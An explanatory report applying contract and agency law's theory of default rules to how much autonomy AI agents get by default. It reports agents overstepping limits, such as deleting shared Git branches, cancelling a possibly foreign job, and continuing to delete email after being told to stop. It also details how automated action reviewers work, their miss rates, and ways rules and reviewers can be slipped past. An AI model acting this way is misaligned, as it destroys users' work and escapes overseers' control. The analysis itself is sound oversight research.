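# Choosing the default level of autonomy for AI assistants: what the theory of legal default rules implies

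## What is decided when an assistant's default level of autonomy is set?

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files and sending messages, choosing each step based on the previous one. People instruct agents in ordinary language, and their instructions leave gaps. An agent's default level of autonomy determines how it handles these gaps for every user who has not chosen a different level, and whoever ships the product sets that default. Contracts also have gaps, and since the 1980s legal scholars have developed a theory of which rules should apply to points the parties didn't settle.

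Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps an internal log of times its agents misbehaved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one case from the log, which began when a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches."

Programmers mostly keep their work in Git, a system that records the successive versions of a project. A branch is a separate line of versions, which lets someone try out a change without disturbing the main one. Finished and abandoned branches pile up, so people occasionally delete them. A remote is another copy of the project, usually on a server that the whole team shares. The same branch can exist on the server and on the user's laptop. The laptop may also hold a "remote-tracking" branch, which records the state of the server's branch when Git last checked it. *Git remote branches and Git's missing terminology* stresses that this is a local branch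 in spite of its name. Deleting a local branch affects only the person who uses that laptop, but deleting a branch on the server removes it for the whole team.

The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a text pattern to match the ones it took to be old, and ran a command to delete them. This is independent initiative, which means acting on the assistant's best judgment of what the user wants, without asking. It could have turned out well, since a user who had been meaning for months to clear old branches from the server would have come back to find the work done.

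Under an ask-first default, the agent would have made the same list and then stopped to ask the user whether she meant only the laptop or the server as well, and what counted as old. Answering takes a few seconds if she is at the keyboard, but if she has gone to lunch, the task waits until she returns.

Literal adherence, which means doing only what the instruction states, is harder to apply here than it sounds. The four-word instruction has no cut-off date and doesn't mention the server. An agent that kept to those words would probably delete only the local branches that were indisputably old, leave the others alone and report what it had left. Yet someone could fairly reply that the words, taken strictly, also cover branches on the server, so following an instruction literally is not necessarily the same as being careful.

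Anthropic treats the deletion as overreach and calls such behaviour "overeager", meaning that the agent understands the goal and is trying to help, but goes beyond what the user asked for or would approve. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, now has a check that would block the command, because the request was vague, the action was destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only her local branches. In another entry, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster for the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's statement of how its models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that is asked to clean up a desktop and deletes all the files. None of these agents refused an instruction or pursued a project of its own, but each guessed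 wrongly about something the instruction left unspecified.

### Reading an instruction and approving an action

"Autonomy" covers two settings that people often confuse. One governs how the assistant interprets an instruction and whether it asks when it is unsure what the user wants. The other governs which actions need approval before they run.

Anthropic's products separate how readily an assistant acts from what it has permission to do. *Prompting best practices* offers two opposite passages that a business can paste into an agent's standing instructions. One tells Claude, when the user's intent is unclear, to infer the most useful likely action and proceed. The other tells it to stick to research and recommendations until the user explicitly requests a change. Neither passage alters the agent's permissions. Claude Code also has a "Proactive" style, in which Claude makes reasonable assumptions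 about routine decisions and starts work at once. According to Anthropic's *Output styles*, switching it on does not change the permission prompts.

Suppose the user with the old branches turns on the Proactive style but still requires her approval for every command. Claude decides what "old" means, and an approval prompt (a request to allow or deny one action) appears before the deletion runs. If she instead turns the Proactive style off and lets commands run without approval, Claude asks her which branches she meant, even though it could have deleted them all without her approval. Claude Code's plan mode combines the two differently, letting the agent explore the project freely but normally preventing it from editing the source until the user approves a plan.

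The settings also differ in how strictly they are enforced. A rule about reading is an instruction that the model usually follows, while a rule about approval is enforced by the program around the model. The Proactive style tells Claude to check with the user before deleting data, but Anthropic distinguishes that check from a permission prompt and warns that nothing enforces an output style. Someone who needs a guarantee therefore has to rely on an approval rule.

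*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out the character Anthropic wants its models to have, says requests should be read "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from. A user who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want new content, and one who asks for a bug fix would like to hear about other bugs but not necessarily have them fixed. The document says Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but it also counts needless check-ins on simple tasks as a fault. To judge whether "clean up old branches" is simple or ambiguous, an agent must notice that the request could affect the server, and an agent that misses this will not know to ask.

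In practice, the two settings can change together. Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with automated review, in which a separate model checks proposed actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Permission modes* adds that auto mode also nudges Claude to keep going without clarifying questions, so a single switch changes both settings. Moving a decision to the approval side also doesn't remove the problem of interpretation, because the reviewing model has to interpret the user's words too. It is instructed to treat whatever the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The agent, which is trying to finish the task, thus reads the four words about branches broadly, while the reviewing model reads them narrowly. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that the reviewer had let through, it found that in most cases the reviewer had identified the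 danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. It had taken a phrase like "clean up the PR" (a PR, or pull request, is a proposal to merge one branch into another) as permission for a step the user never named.

### Default rules and immutable rules

Contract lawyers distinguish default rules, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise, from immutable rules, which the parties cannot change. Under American sales law, for example, the place of delivery is the seller's place of business unless the parties choose another, but no contract can disclaim the duty of good faith. *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (Ayres and Gertner, 1989), the starting point for most later work, traces the word "default" to computing, the field to which this report applies the legal theory.

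AI developers make much the same distinction. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as the assistant's "best guess" when neither the user nor the business building on the model has stated a preference. Either can override defaults but not hard rules, which are mostly prohibitions on things like contributing to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm. OpenAI wants relatively few hard rules.

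Anthropic has built the distinction into the settings for automated review. A "soft" block stops a destructive action until the user clears it with a message that specifically describes the action. For example, asking Claude to force-push this branch clears the block on force-pushing, which overwrites a branch's history on the server, but asking it to "clean up the repo" does not. The user cannot clear a "hard" block with any message.

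Despite their name, the hard blocks can sometimes be changed. A user working alone can edit the list in her own settings file, and if she leaves out one placeholder, she removes the built-in rule against sending data outside. An employee whose company manages the settings can add entries but cannot remove the company's. The same rule may therefore be a default for one user and immutable for another, depending on who controls the settings.

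### Why contracts and instructions have gaps

Default rules matter only because agreements are incomplete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise looks complete, but the parties surely did not mean that the seller must deliver even if a hurricane destroys the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

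Some gaps in contracts exist because writing terms takes money and thought, and most of the terms would never matter. Others exist because nobody foresaw the event, or because a court could not verify it afterwards. Parties also leave gaps deliberately, because they expect to renegotiate when they know more or prefer to leave the matter to a court that will have better information than they do. One party may also stay silent to gain an advantage. For example, a pea farmer who insists on a storm clause suggests to the buyer that his fields are prone to storm damage, which might lower the price he gets.

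Whatever the reason for the gap, someone has to bear the loss when the hurricane comes, and a court that declines to add a term still decides who bears it. Most of the scholarship is about what the court should do instead. It might supply the term that most such parties would have chosen (a majoritarian default), or sometimes a term that one party dislikes enough to speak up beforehand (a penalty default).

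Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a computer scientist and a legal scholar, argue that reward functions, the scores that AI systems learn to maximise in training, are incomplete for largely the same reasons as contracts. Designers cannot think of every circumstance, and they save engineering effort as contracting parties save drafting effort. They do not know how to express some of what they care about in a form a machine can learn from, which corresponds to a contract term that no court could verify. They also release systems expecting to revise them, as parties plan to renegotiate. In one of the paper's examples, OpenAI rewarded a boat-racing program for points, and the program circled the point-scoring targets without ever finishing the race. On this view misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and the sensible aim is to design well around it.

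The argument also applies fairly well to plain-language instructions, which the paper does not discuss. The user with the old branches may have thought that explaining exactly what she meant would take longer than doing the job herself. She may not have known that the agent could reach the server, or she may have planned to correct it as it worked.

The effect of an incomplete instruction depends on what is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests coding agents on tasks in which the goal, the context or the constraints are missing or ambiguous. Agents completed least when the gap was in the goal, more when it was in the context, and most when it was in the constraints, where they came closest to their results with full instructions. The ranking changes under other measures, such as compliance with the constraints. All the incomplete versions used more tokens (the units of text that a model processes)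 on average than the full one. The branch request is perhaps best seen as missing a constraint, "local only". The result fits this reading, because a missing constraint does little to stop an agent from finishing, so nothing draws attention to the gap.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider what fills the gaps in contracts between humans to be the most important part of the comparison. They borrow a thought experiment in which a robot has learned to carry boxes across an empty room, and one day a vase stands in its path. The robot is rewarded only for carrying boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A human worker whose written contract also covers only boxes walks around the vase, because her real contract includes implied terms supplied by courts and shared customs. If she breaks it, she may have to pay for it, lose her job, get a bad name or feel ashamed, and she can predict all this without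 anyone having written it down. She also adapts to the situation. If the boxes held medical equipment for trauma patients, she might well go straight through, unless the vase was sacred to the people she was trying to help. Programming in such norms one by one seems to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They conjecture that any robust solution will need machines that can read a community's norms and predict what it would condemn.

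A present-day assistant is in a better position than their robot because it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing and rarely needs to be told about things like the vase. But in the branch case, the assistant needed to know what this user meant and what her team keeps on its server, which it could not work out from general knowledge of norms. It could work out from that knowledge that colleagues mind losing their work, which is a reason to ask.

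Lawyers have also started to make the comparison in the other direction. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a law article on using AI to complete human contracts, likens a contract to a radio signal with enough redundancy for a listener to reconstruct the missing part. That seems plausible for a forty-page commercial contract, but a four-word instruction has almost no redundancy, so an assistant has to rely more on the default to fill in what is missing.

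### Where the comparison is loose

Some clever legal arguments about defaults concern a party who hides information to get a better deal. But a user and an assistant don't bargain over an instruction, since the assistant gives up nothing in return for it and has no price to protect. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say that the strategic reasons for silence do not translate as obviously as the others. A user who leaves out the word "local" is more likely to be in a hurry than to be hiding information.

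The user and the assistant are not adversaries. In principle, an AI system shares a goal with the person who designs it, since that person sets the goal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield qualify this: if the goal the system actually learned differs from what people want, their interests can conflict much as those of a principal and a self-interested employee do. Still, the incidents Anthropic knew of when it tuned its reviewing model were cases of overeager help and honest mistakes. A default for such an agent mostly has to manage misunderstanding rather than restrain an opponent, although deleting code branches by mistake does as much damage as deleting them on purpose.

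Another difference is that a court fills the gap after the event, while the assistant fills it beforehand, in seconds. The court has evidence from both sides and can order the loser to pay, but there may be no remedy if the assistant guesses wrong.

The comparison with contract law is weakest on who writes the rule. Legislatures and judges write the defaults of contract law, and they have no stake in the sales those defaults govern. The developer both writes the assistant's default and sells the assistant, so it resembles a company drafting its own standard terms more than a court. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the starting setting on several of its plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports, among other results, that users of the mode at its business customers ship about 25% more pull requests. Most of those users may well want the change, but Anthropic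 makes its money from the work that Claude does, so it would have had a reason to make the change even if they did not.

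## What do AI agents do by default today?

In December 2026, a new Claude Code session in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code starts in auto mode unless someone has chosen otherwise. In this mode, most actions run without an approval prompt, and a reviewing model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, checks the ones that could do damage. In May 2026, OpenAI documented a different default for its programming agent, Codex, which worked freely inside a restricted area of the user's computer and asked before doing anything outside it. Each product offers something close to the other's default as an option, so the difference matters mainly to people who keep the default settings.

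### From approval to automated review

Claude Code originally needed the user's approval for every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), which introduced auto mode as a preview on 24 March, called this default "purposefully conservative". Auto mode became generally available on 10 July, but users still had to choose it. On 7 August Anthropic announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. The mode stayed optional for Enterprise customers and for people who use Claude through its API (the interface that lets other software call the model) or through cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, because Anthropic wanted to give their administrators time to review the change.

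According to Anthropic's release notes for Claude Code, the company stopped charging Enterprise and API customers for auto mode's classifier on 19 September. Auto mode became the default for interactive sessions through outside cloud providers on 25 September, and for every plan and provider on 28 September.

On 29 September, Anthropic extended the new default to some unattended runs, in which a script launches Claude Code and nobody is at the keyboard. On 16 October, it returned them to Manual mode, its name for the old ask-first setting. Because nobody is there to ask, Claude Code denies any action that needs approval unless the script's author has arranged another way to approve it. So when nobody has chosen a mode, a command that runs in a terminal may fail in a script.

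In October the change also spread beyond programming. Anthropic updated its August announcement on 22 October to say that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It plans to email Enterprise administrators before making the same change in their organisations. Since 4 November, the setup command for agents that businesses build on Anthropic's platform has also applied automated review to the agents' built-in tools, under the label "Judge risky actions", unless the business chooses another setting.

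Claude Code still starts in Manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, and for sessions running a model that auto mode doesn't support. Users who had already picked a starting mode other than auto keep it, although Claude Code may prompt them once to switch. Settings files still use the value "default" for Manual mode, even though it is no longer the default.

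### What happens to an action in auto mode

Claude Code checks each proposed action in a fixed series of steps, and the first step that applies determines what happens to it. The first step is the user's rules, which can allow an action, deny it or require the user's approval. In auto mode, narrow rules still apply, such as one that lets Claude run a project's tests. But Claude Code ignores very broad rules, such as one allowing every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.

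If no rule applies, what happens next depends on the kind of action. Reading files, searching text and editing files inside the project need no approval, apart from edits to certain protected files. Anthropic reasons that the user can review edits afterwards with Git or a similar system. The first time Claude tries to read a file outside the project, the user gets a prompt. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and actions in other services. In the case of the old branches, Claude could list them without approval, but the command to delete them would go to the classifier.

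The classifier works in two stages. The first answers only yes or no, and Anthropic instructed it to err on the side of blocking. In a test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' real work, it wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, which would be very frustrating in daily use. The second stage reasons about the flagged actions before deciding, which reduced the share wrongly blocked to 0.4%. However, it also let through more actions that should have been blocked. On 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, the first stage alone missed 6.6%, while the two stages together missed 17%, or about nine cases. The sample is small, and Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model and rewritten some of its rules, so the figures describe the original design better than the current product.

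The classifier's decisions depend as much on what it reads as on its rules. When Claude Code requests a review itself (Anthropic's servers now handle many reviews), the classifier receives the user's messages, the project's file of standing instructions, and the commands and other actions Claude has taken, except for simple lookups. It doesn't receive Claude's explanations or the results of those actions. Anthropic leaves out the explanations because Claude might persuade the classifier that the user had already agreed to something, and the results because a web page or file could contain instructions planted by an attacker.

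Because the classifier doesn't see Claude's explanations or the results of its actions, it sometimes lacks information it needs. If Claude tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't tell whether Claude found it in a list or made it up. But when Anthropic tested adding the explanations and results, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions. Showing it only the actions, without the user's messages, led to the fewest misses, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for, because it couldn't see their requests.

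Many of the default block rules depend on whether the user named the thing at risk. The classifier blocks Claude from deleting a database or similar resource that it didn't create and the user didn't name, and from clearing a shared temporary folder by pattern instead of by file name. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and the classifier caught Claude choosing a role with full administrative control of the company's cloud account.

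The message that clears a soft block has to be just as specific. The user has to name the branch, not just tell Claude "you can force-push", and the permission covers one action unless she says it also covers later ones.

The rules change between versions. The classifier at first blocked Claude from pushing changes straight to a project's main branch, but now allows this by default. Users who stayed in auto mode therefore got a more permissive default without changing any settings.

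Claude can also hand part of a task to another copy of itself. The classifier checks the assignment before the second copy starts, because the assignment takes the place of the user's message in that copy, so everything in it would look as if the user had authorised it.

After a block, Claude is usually told which rule it broke and looks for a safer way to continue. The user sees a notification and can approve the action from a list. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and approval prompts return. Users can't change either limit. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. An unattended run has no prompts to return to, so Claude continues without the blocked action. The original version ended the run instead. At the payroll company Gusto, about one session in ten has included at least one block.

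### Codex and the sandbox

Codex relies first on a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on whatever the agent runs. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox, which determines what a command can access, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask. Under the May 2026 defaults, Codex could read files, edit them and run commands inside the current project folder. It needed approval to use the network or edit files elsewhere. For folders without version control, Codex recommended a stricter setting that required approval before any edit, presumably because mistakes there are harder to undo.

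Under these defaults, an agent told to clean up old branches would probably have had to ask the user before deleting them. Codex protects the folder where Git keeps its records, so deleting even a local branch means going outside the sandbox, and deleting one on the server requires network access.

Codex can also send such requests to a second agent instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the sandbox stays the same. In May the option was off unless the user or an administrator turned it on.

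OpenAI introduced Auto-review, which has an agent review actions in place of the user, because people were avoiding approval prompts in ways that left them less protected, such as switching off the sandbox. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex. Of the 10,000, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone to ask for approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, which left three interruptions. Trębacz and colleagues call Auto-review "a safer default", and OpenAI's staff already used it for most of their work in the Codex desktop app, but OpenAI kept the user as the default reviewer for its customers.

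Unlike Anthropic's classifier, OpenAI's reviewer can read the results of earlier commands and the messages that the main agent has shown to the user. It can't read the agent's hidden reasoning. Access to earlier results lets it check where a job number came from, which Anthropic's classifier often can't do. But it is also exposed to hostile text in those results and to the main agent's own account of what it is doing. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, but don't say whether this exposure was the cause.

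OpenAI and Anthropic also handle denied actions somewhat differently. OpenAI tells Codex not to pursue the same outcome by another route, and it ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Anthropic tells Claude not to work around a block. For a time it also told Claude that a denial covered the outcome and not only the exact command, but it removed that wording on 7 October.

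Codex and Claude Code differ more in which actions they review. Codex's reviewer considers only actions that would cross the sandbox boundary, so according to OpenAI's description, a command that deletes unsaved work inside the project folder can run without review. Claude Code first checks whether there is any unsaved work to lose, then sends the command to the classifier. But the sandbox doesn't depend on a model's judgment. A command without network access can't send a file anywhere, even if a reviewer would have considered it harmless.

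### Five products before the change

Programming agents are unusually well documented, but for other assistants the best evidence on defaults comes from people who tested the settings. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five products in late May and early June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (Anthropic's desktop agent for office work), ChatGPT's chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode and Codex. They gave the chatbots access to a test Gmail account and the desktop agents access to a folder. They then set similar tasks under each available setting, and finally revoked the permission to check whether access had ended.

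ChatGPT's two modes had nearly opposite defaults. In chat mode, ChatGPT asked for approval before every action that its permissions covered, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. In agent mode, where ChatGPT operates a browser on a remote computer, they found no permission settings. It opened Gmail without asking, which it would not have done in chat mode. Users who switched from chat mode to agent mode may not have realised that they were also switching from ask-first to independent initiative.

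The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", Claude sometimes created an email draft without asking. The browser's log showed that the system had marked the action as needing no approval, and when the researchers asked Claude why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. The inference had some justification, since drafting an email was the sort of task they had set, and a draft is easy to delete. But "Needs approval" means that Claude should ask first, and users could be sure of stopping such actions only by blocking the tool completely.

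Cowork asked for permission before it used a folder, but the researchers couldn't revoke that permission afterwards. New sessions started without it, but old sessions kept it and could be reopened. Codex did best on openness because its automated review had a visible switch that was off by default, although the switch covered every tool in a session at once.

Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents tend towards one of two extremes, either constant prompts or an automated reviewer that users can barely see or control. Their study covered only five products and a handful of tasks, too few to support a general rule with much confidence, and its results are already dated. By the end of October, automated review was the announced default in most Claude apps. The announcement at least disclosed a practice that the chatbot had already partly followed under an inaccurate label.

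### What the agent does with a vague request

Even if a user has every approval setting the way she wants it, an agent may guess when she would rather be asked. Claude's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec both largely leave the model to judge when to ask, and neither can specify in advance whether an instruction like "clean up old branches" is clear enough to act on.

A product's built-in instructions can affect whether an agent asks or guesses. In auto mode, they discourage clarifying questions. Anthropic says that Claude still asks when the user's prompt or a skill (a reusable set of instructions) explicitly relies on it. So a user who writes "show me the list before you delete anything" should still see the list. If she writes only "clean up old branches", Claude is more likely to guess what she means than it would be in Manual mode.

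The classifier partly makes up for this by interpreting vague requests narrowly. It treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order to start fixing. But it only checks actions, and many wrong guesses do no damage that it would detect. If a user wants an essay tightened and Claude rewrites the argument, the edit is an ordinary change to a project file, and no reviewer looks at it. Only asking first protects against that kind of mistake, and auto mode makes Claude less likely to ask.

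A business can use Anthropic's ready-made prompt passages to make Claude more or less likely to act without asking, and a user can make it more likely with the Proactive style. Claude Code's "dontAsk" mode goes furthest, since it disables the tool Claude uses to ask the user questions. Anthropic intends it for automated jobs, where nobody would answer.

### A sentence in the prompt is not a setting

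Many people who want an assistant to ask before acting will tell it to do so. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes an AI safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop. Yan concludes that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily enforced, and that a person may step in too late once an agent is running by itself.

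Claude Code does more to enforce such sentences. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier treats it as a reason to block pushes that the default rules would allow. The restriction lasts until the user lifts it, and Claude can't lift it by deciding that some condition has been met. But Claude Code doesn't store the sentence as a rule. The classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so the restriction is lost if the sentence disappears when Claude Code condenses older messages in a long session. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which Claude Code applies in every mode, whatever the conversation contains.

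The rules that users write also have gaps. A user can require a prompt, even in auto mode, for any command that begins with "git push". But Git accepts the same command with an option between the two words, and Anthropic warns that the rule doesn't match that version. An update can also narrow what a rule covers. Since 9 November, Claude Code has shown no approval prompt for the actions of "mods", add-ons that can change how Claude Code behaves, even where the user has written a rule requiring one. Deny rules still block these actions.

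## How much discretion does the law give human agents by default?

The law sets a default level of initiative for each kind of work, much as a developer does for an AI agent, and the person giving the instructions can widen or narrow it. An office assistant told to get a document to another city by morning can choose the courier. A son who manages his mother's finances under a general power of attorney can sell her shares but can't give them away. A stockbroker usually can't choose which shares to buy for a client.

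### Actual and implied authority

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. American agency law comes mostly from judges' decisions, and the usual summary is the Restatement (Third) of Agency. No legislature enacted the Restatement, but courts find it highly persuasive. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the Restatement's main rules.

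An agent's "actual authority" determines what she may do. She has authority to act if, when she acts, she reasonably believes from the principal's words or conduct that the principal wants her to act that way. If she thinks the principal would object, she lacks authority even if the instruction is ambiguous. She also lacks it if her belief that the principal wants her to act is sincere but unreasonable.

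Express authority covers what the principal told the agent to do. Implied authority covers acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a set of teaching materials, gives the example of an agent told to drive a package across the country, who may buy petrol at the principal's expense. Implied authority can reach quite far. Desai and Riedl, a law professor and a computer scientist, cite a 1999 case in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) in which authority to recruit and hire workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included authority to arrange their housing and transport.

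An agent also has to interpret her instructions. If she knows what the principal means by a phrase, that meaning governs, however odd it is. Otherwise she must read the phrase as a reasonable person in her position would, considering the context, the facts she has notice of and her duty to the principal.

Suppose the user with the old branches had given her four-word instruction to a junior colleague. He could list the branches, since that is incidental to the task. If he knew from last month that by "old branches" she means the finished ones on the server, he could delete those. If he didn't, he would have to consider that the whole team uses the server and that someone might lose work. It is hard to see how he could then reasonably believe that her instruction authorised him to delete shared branches.

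Desai and Riedl describe a boss who, at 3 p.m., hands an assistant a document that must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The boss stresses the urgency, sets no price limit, and picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant sends the document by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the Postal Service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had implied authority to do this, given the boss's stress on urgency and the lack of a price limit. The boss may regret having left so much open, but the Restatement holds principals to their agents' reasonable choices.

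Implied authority protects the assistant. An agent who stays within her authority can claim her expenses back, but one who exceeds it may have to pay them herself, forfeit her wages or become liable for the deal. If implied authority were much narrower, she would bear the risk of every detail her boss forgot to mention, and a sensible assistant would ask about all of them.

The law protects principals by requiring agents to act only within their actual authority and to obey all lawful instructions. In one of Open Casebook's exercises, Paul hires Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books, and Adam may sign a purchase agreement for them. But the seller, Paul's nemesis from junior high, has added a clause that sends any claim over the bullying Paul suffered there to private arbitration. Adam has no authority to agree to that clause, because a request to buy books doesn't reasonably include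 giving up an unrelated right to a trial. The exercise draws on a 2018 case in which the court held that a tax and estate-planning lawyer lacked authority to sign an arbitration agreement that came with a hospital admission form. An AI agent that accepts a website's terms to finish a purchase is in much the same position as Adam.

Authority can also end partway through a task. It lapses when circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer agree. The principal can generally revoke it at any time, even after promising not to, and the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice. One open-source AI agent went on deleting a researcher's email after she told it to stop. A human assistant who did the same would have been acting without authority from that point on.

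The default is much stricter where the agent stands to gain. She may not take a benefit from the other side of a deal, compete with the principal or use the principal's property for her own purposes. The principal can consent to this, but only if the agent has disclosed the facts that would affect the decision. The consent must also cover a specific act or a specified type of act that is normal in the relationship. "Do as you see fit" might therefore let an assistant choose an expensive courier, but it wouldn't let her choose one that pays her a commission.

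### Powers of attorney

A power of attorney is a document that authorises an agent to manage the property of another person, the principal. The principal may later lose the capacity to supervise the agent or revoke the document, and the agent is usually a relative, who may expect to inherit. The *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006) is a model law that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws (NCCUSL) wrote for American states to adopt. It consists mainly of default rules, and it treats some of the agent's acts very differently from others.

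If the document grants authority to do everything the principal could do, the agent can sell her house, trade her shares, run her business, settle her lawsuits and file her tax returns. He can also do what those jobs usually require, such as hiring an accountant or reading correspondence meant for her.

But he needs express permission in the document to give away her property, create or change a trust during her lifetime, change who receives an account or insurance policy at her death, waive her right to a survivor's pension, or delegate his authority. NCCUSL explains in its official comments that these acts put the principal's property and estate plans at risk, so nobody should infer permission for them from a general grant. Some states have enacted the list, and the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023) contains it almost word for word.

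Under a general grant of authority, an agent can sell a house worth half a million dollars but needs express permission to give away a teapot, so the requirement doesn't depend on the size of the transaction. A sale at a fair price leaves the principal about as rich as before, while a gift leaves her poorer, and the recipient may well be the agent or one of his children.

Unless the document provides otherwise, even an agent with express permission to make gifts can give each recipient no more per year than the federal gift-tax exclusion, or twice that if the principal's spouse agrees to share the gift. An agent who isn't the principal's spouse, ancestor or descendant can't give anything to himself or his dependants without further permission. A spouse can do so because the drafters wanted her to be able to continue the couple's usual family gifts.

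The principal can alter all these limits and even relax the agent's duty of loyalty. But a few of the Act's rules are immutable. Whatever the document says, the agent must act in good faith, stay within the authority it grants and do what he knows the principal reasonably expects. If he doesn't know what she expects, he must act in her best interest.

NCCUSL's drafters had some evidence that the rule on gifts would be welcome. In a survey with 371 responses from 44 jurisdictions, more than 70% agreed that the law should require express authority for gifts. However, the survey went to lawyers who specialise in estate and elder law, and they may be more cautious than their clients because they see the cases that go wrong.

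The rule also makes up for a check that the Act removes. Banks often used to refuse powers of attorney, so the Act penalises unreasonable refusals and, in exchange, doesn't require banks to investigate the agent. Because nobody checks the transaction as it happens, the drafters put the safeguard into the wording of the grant. Similarly, a Git server normally carries out any deletion requested with valid credentials.

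### Stockbrokers

Brokers in the United States start with far less discretion. FINRA, the body that oversees American brokerage firms, doesn't let a broker trade at his own discretion until the customer has authorised a named individual and the firm has accepted the account, both in writing (*3260. Discretionary Accounts*). The firm must then promptly approve each discretionary order in writing and review the account often.

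Without that authorisation, the broker can still choose the time and price of a trade, but only for a definite amount of a specified security. If a customer orders 100 shares of a particular company, the broker can wait for a better price in the afternoon. An instruction to "put ten thousand into something safe" leaves the choice of security open, so the broker has to ask the customer. The discretion over time and price expires at the end of the business day unless the customer has signed and dated a written extension, though the time limit is looser for some institutional accounts.

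The rule mainly protects against trading that benefits the broker more than the customer. A broker who earns a commission on each trade makes money by trading often, whether or not the customer profits. FINRA therefore also prohibits discretionary trades that are excessive in size or frequency for the customer's resources, even with written authorisation.

A customer's silence counts as consent in one narrow case. A firm can move customers in bulk from one money-market fund to another, for instance when the funds merge, by sending a letter and waiting at least 30 days for objections. The letter must compare the fees and include the new fund's prospectus. The exchange is at net asset value, so customers hold the same value in the new fund as in the old.

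A son with a general power of attorney can thus sell his mother's shares on his own judgment, but her broker can't make the same sale without her approval. The son may have a conflict of interest too, but unlike the broker, he doesn't normally earn a fee on every sale.

### Which acts need express permission

An agent generally has broad implied authority to take the ordinary steps towards a stated goal, but needs express permission for acts that could use up the principal's property or benefit the agent. Irreversibility also matters, but it isn't decisive. A house sale is very hard to undo, yet a general power of attorney covers it. An auctioneer hired to accept bids may commit the owner to a sale by accepting one. The law allows irreversible steps when they are plainly part of the job and the principal gets fair value. It is much less likely to allow them when the principal gets nothing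 back or the step lies outside the task.

Deleting a shared branch is closer to a gift than to a sale, since the user gives something up and gets only tidiness in return. But she did ask for a clean-up, which presumably involves deleting something. A human agent could probably delete obviously finished local branches, but would need clearer instructions to delete the ones on the server. The soft blocks in Claude Code, which lift only when the user describes the specific action, set roughly the same boundary.

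An agent's implied authority also seems to depend on how well the principal can supervise. The boss with the urgent document will see the courier's bill the next day and can set a price limit next time. A woman with dementia can't notice that her savings are shrinking, so the law requires her decision while she can still make it. By this reasoning, an AI agent that runs overnight with nobody watching should have less implied authority than the same agent given the same instruction while working beside its user.

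### Courts and unclear statutes

A court that has to apply an unclear statute can't ask the legislature what it meant. In *Statutory Default Rules*, Elhauge (2008) argues that even when the text and legislative history give no clear answer, a judge can remain the legislature's "honest agent" by choosing the reading that is likely to satisfy it best. He means the reading the legislature would actually enact if it took up the question, allowing for committees, vetoes and the next election. Many other scholars think judges in this position have no choice but to decide for themselves which reading would be best.

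Elhauge takes contract law as his model. If a contract doesn't say when payment is due, courts make it due on delivery, because they believe most parties would want that. For statutes, he would have courts look first for reliable official evidence of what the current legislature would enact, such as a recent related law. If there is none, they should estimate what the enacting legislature would have wanted.

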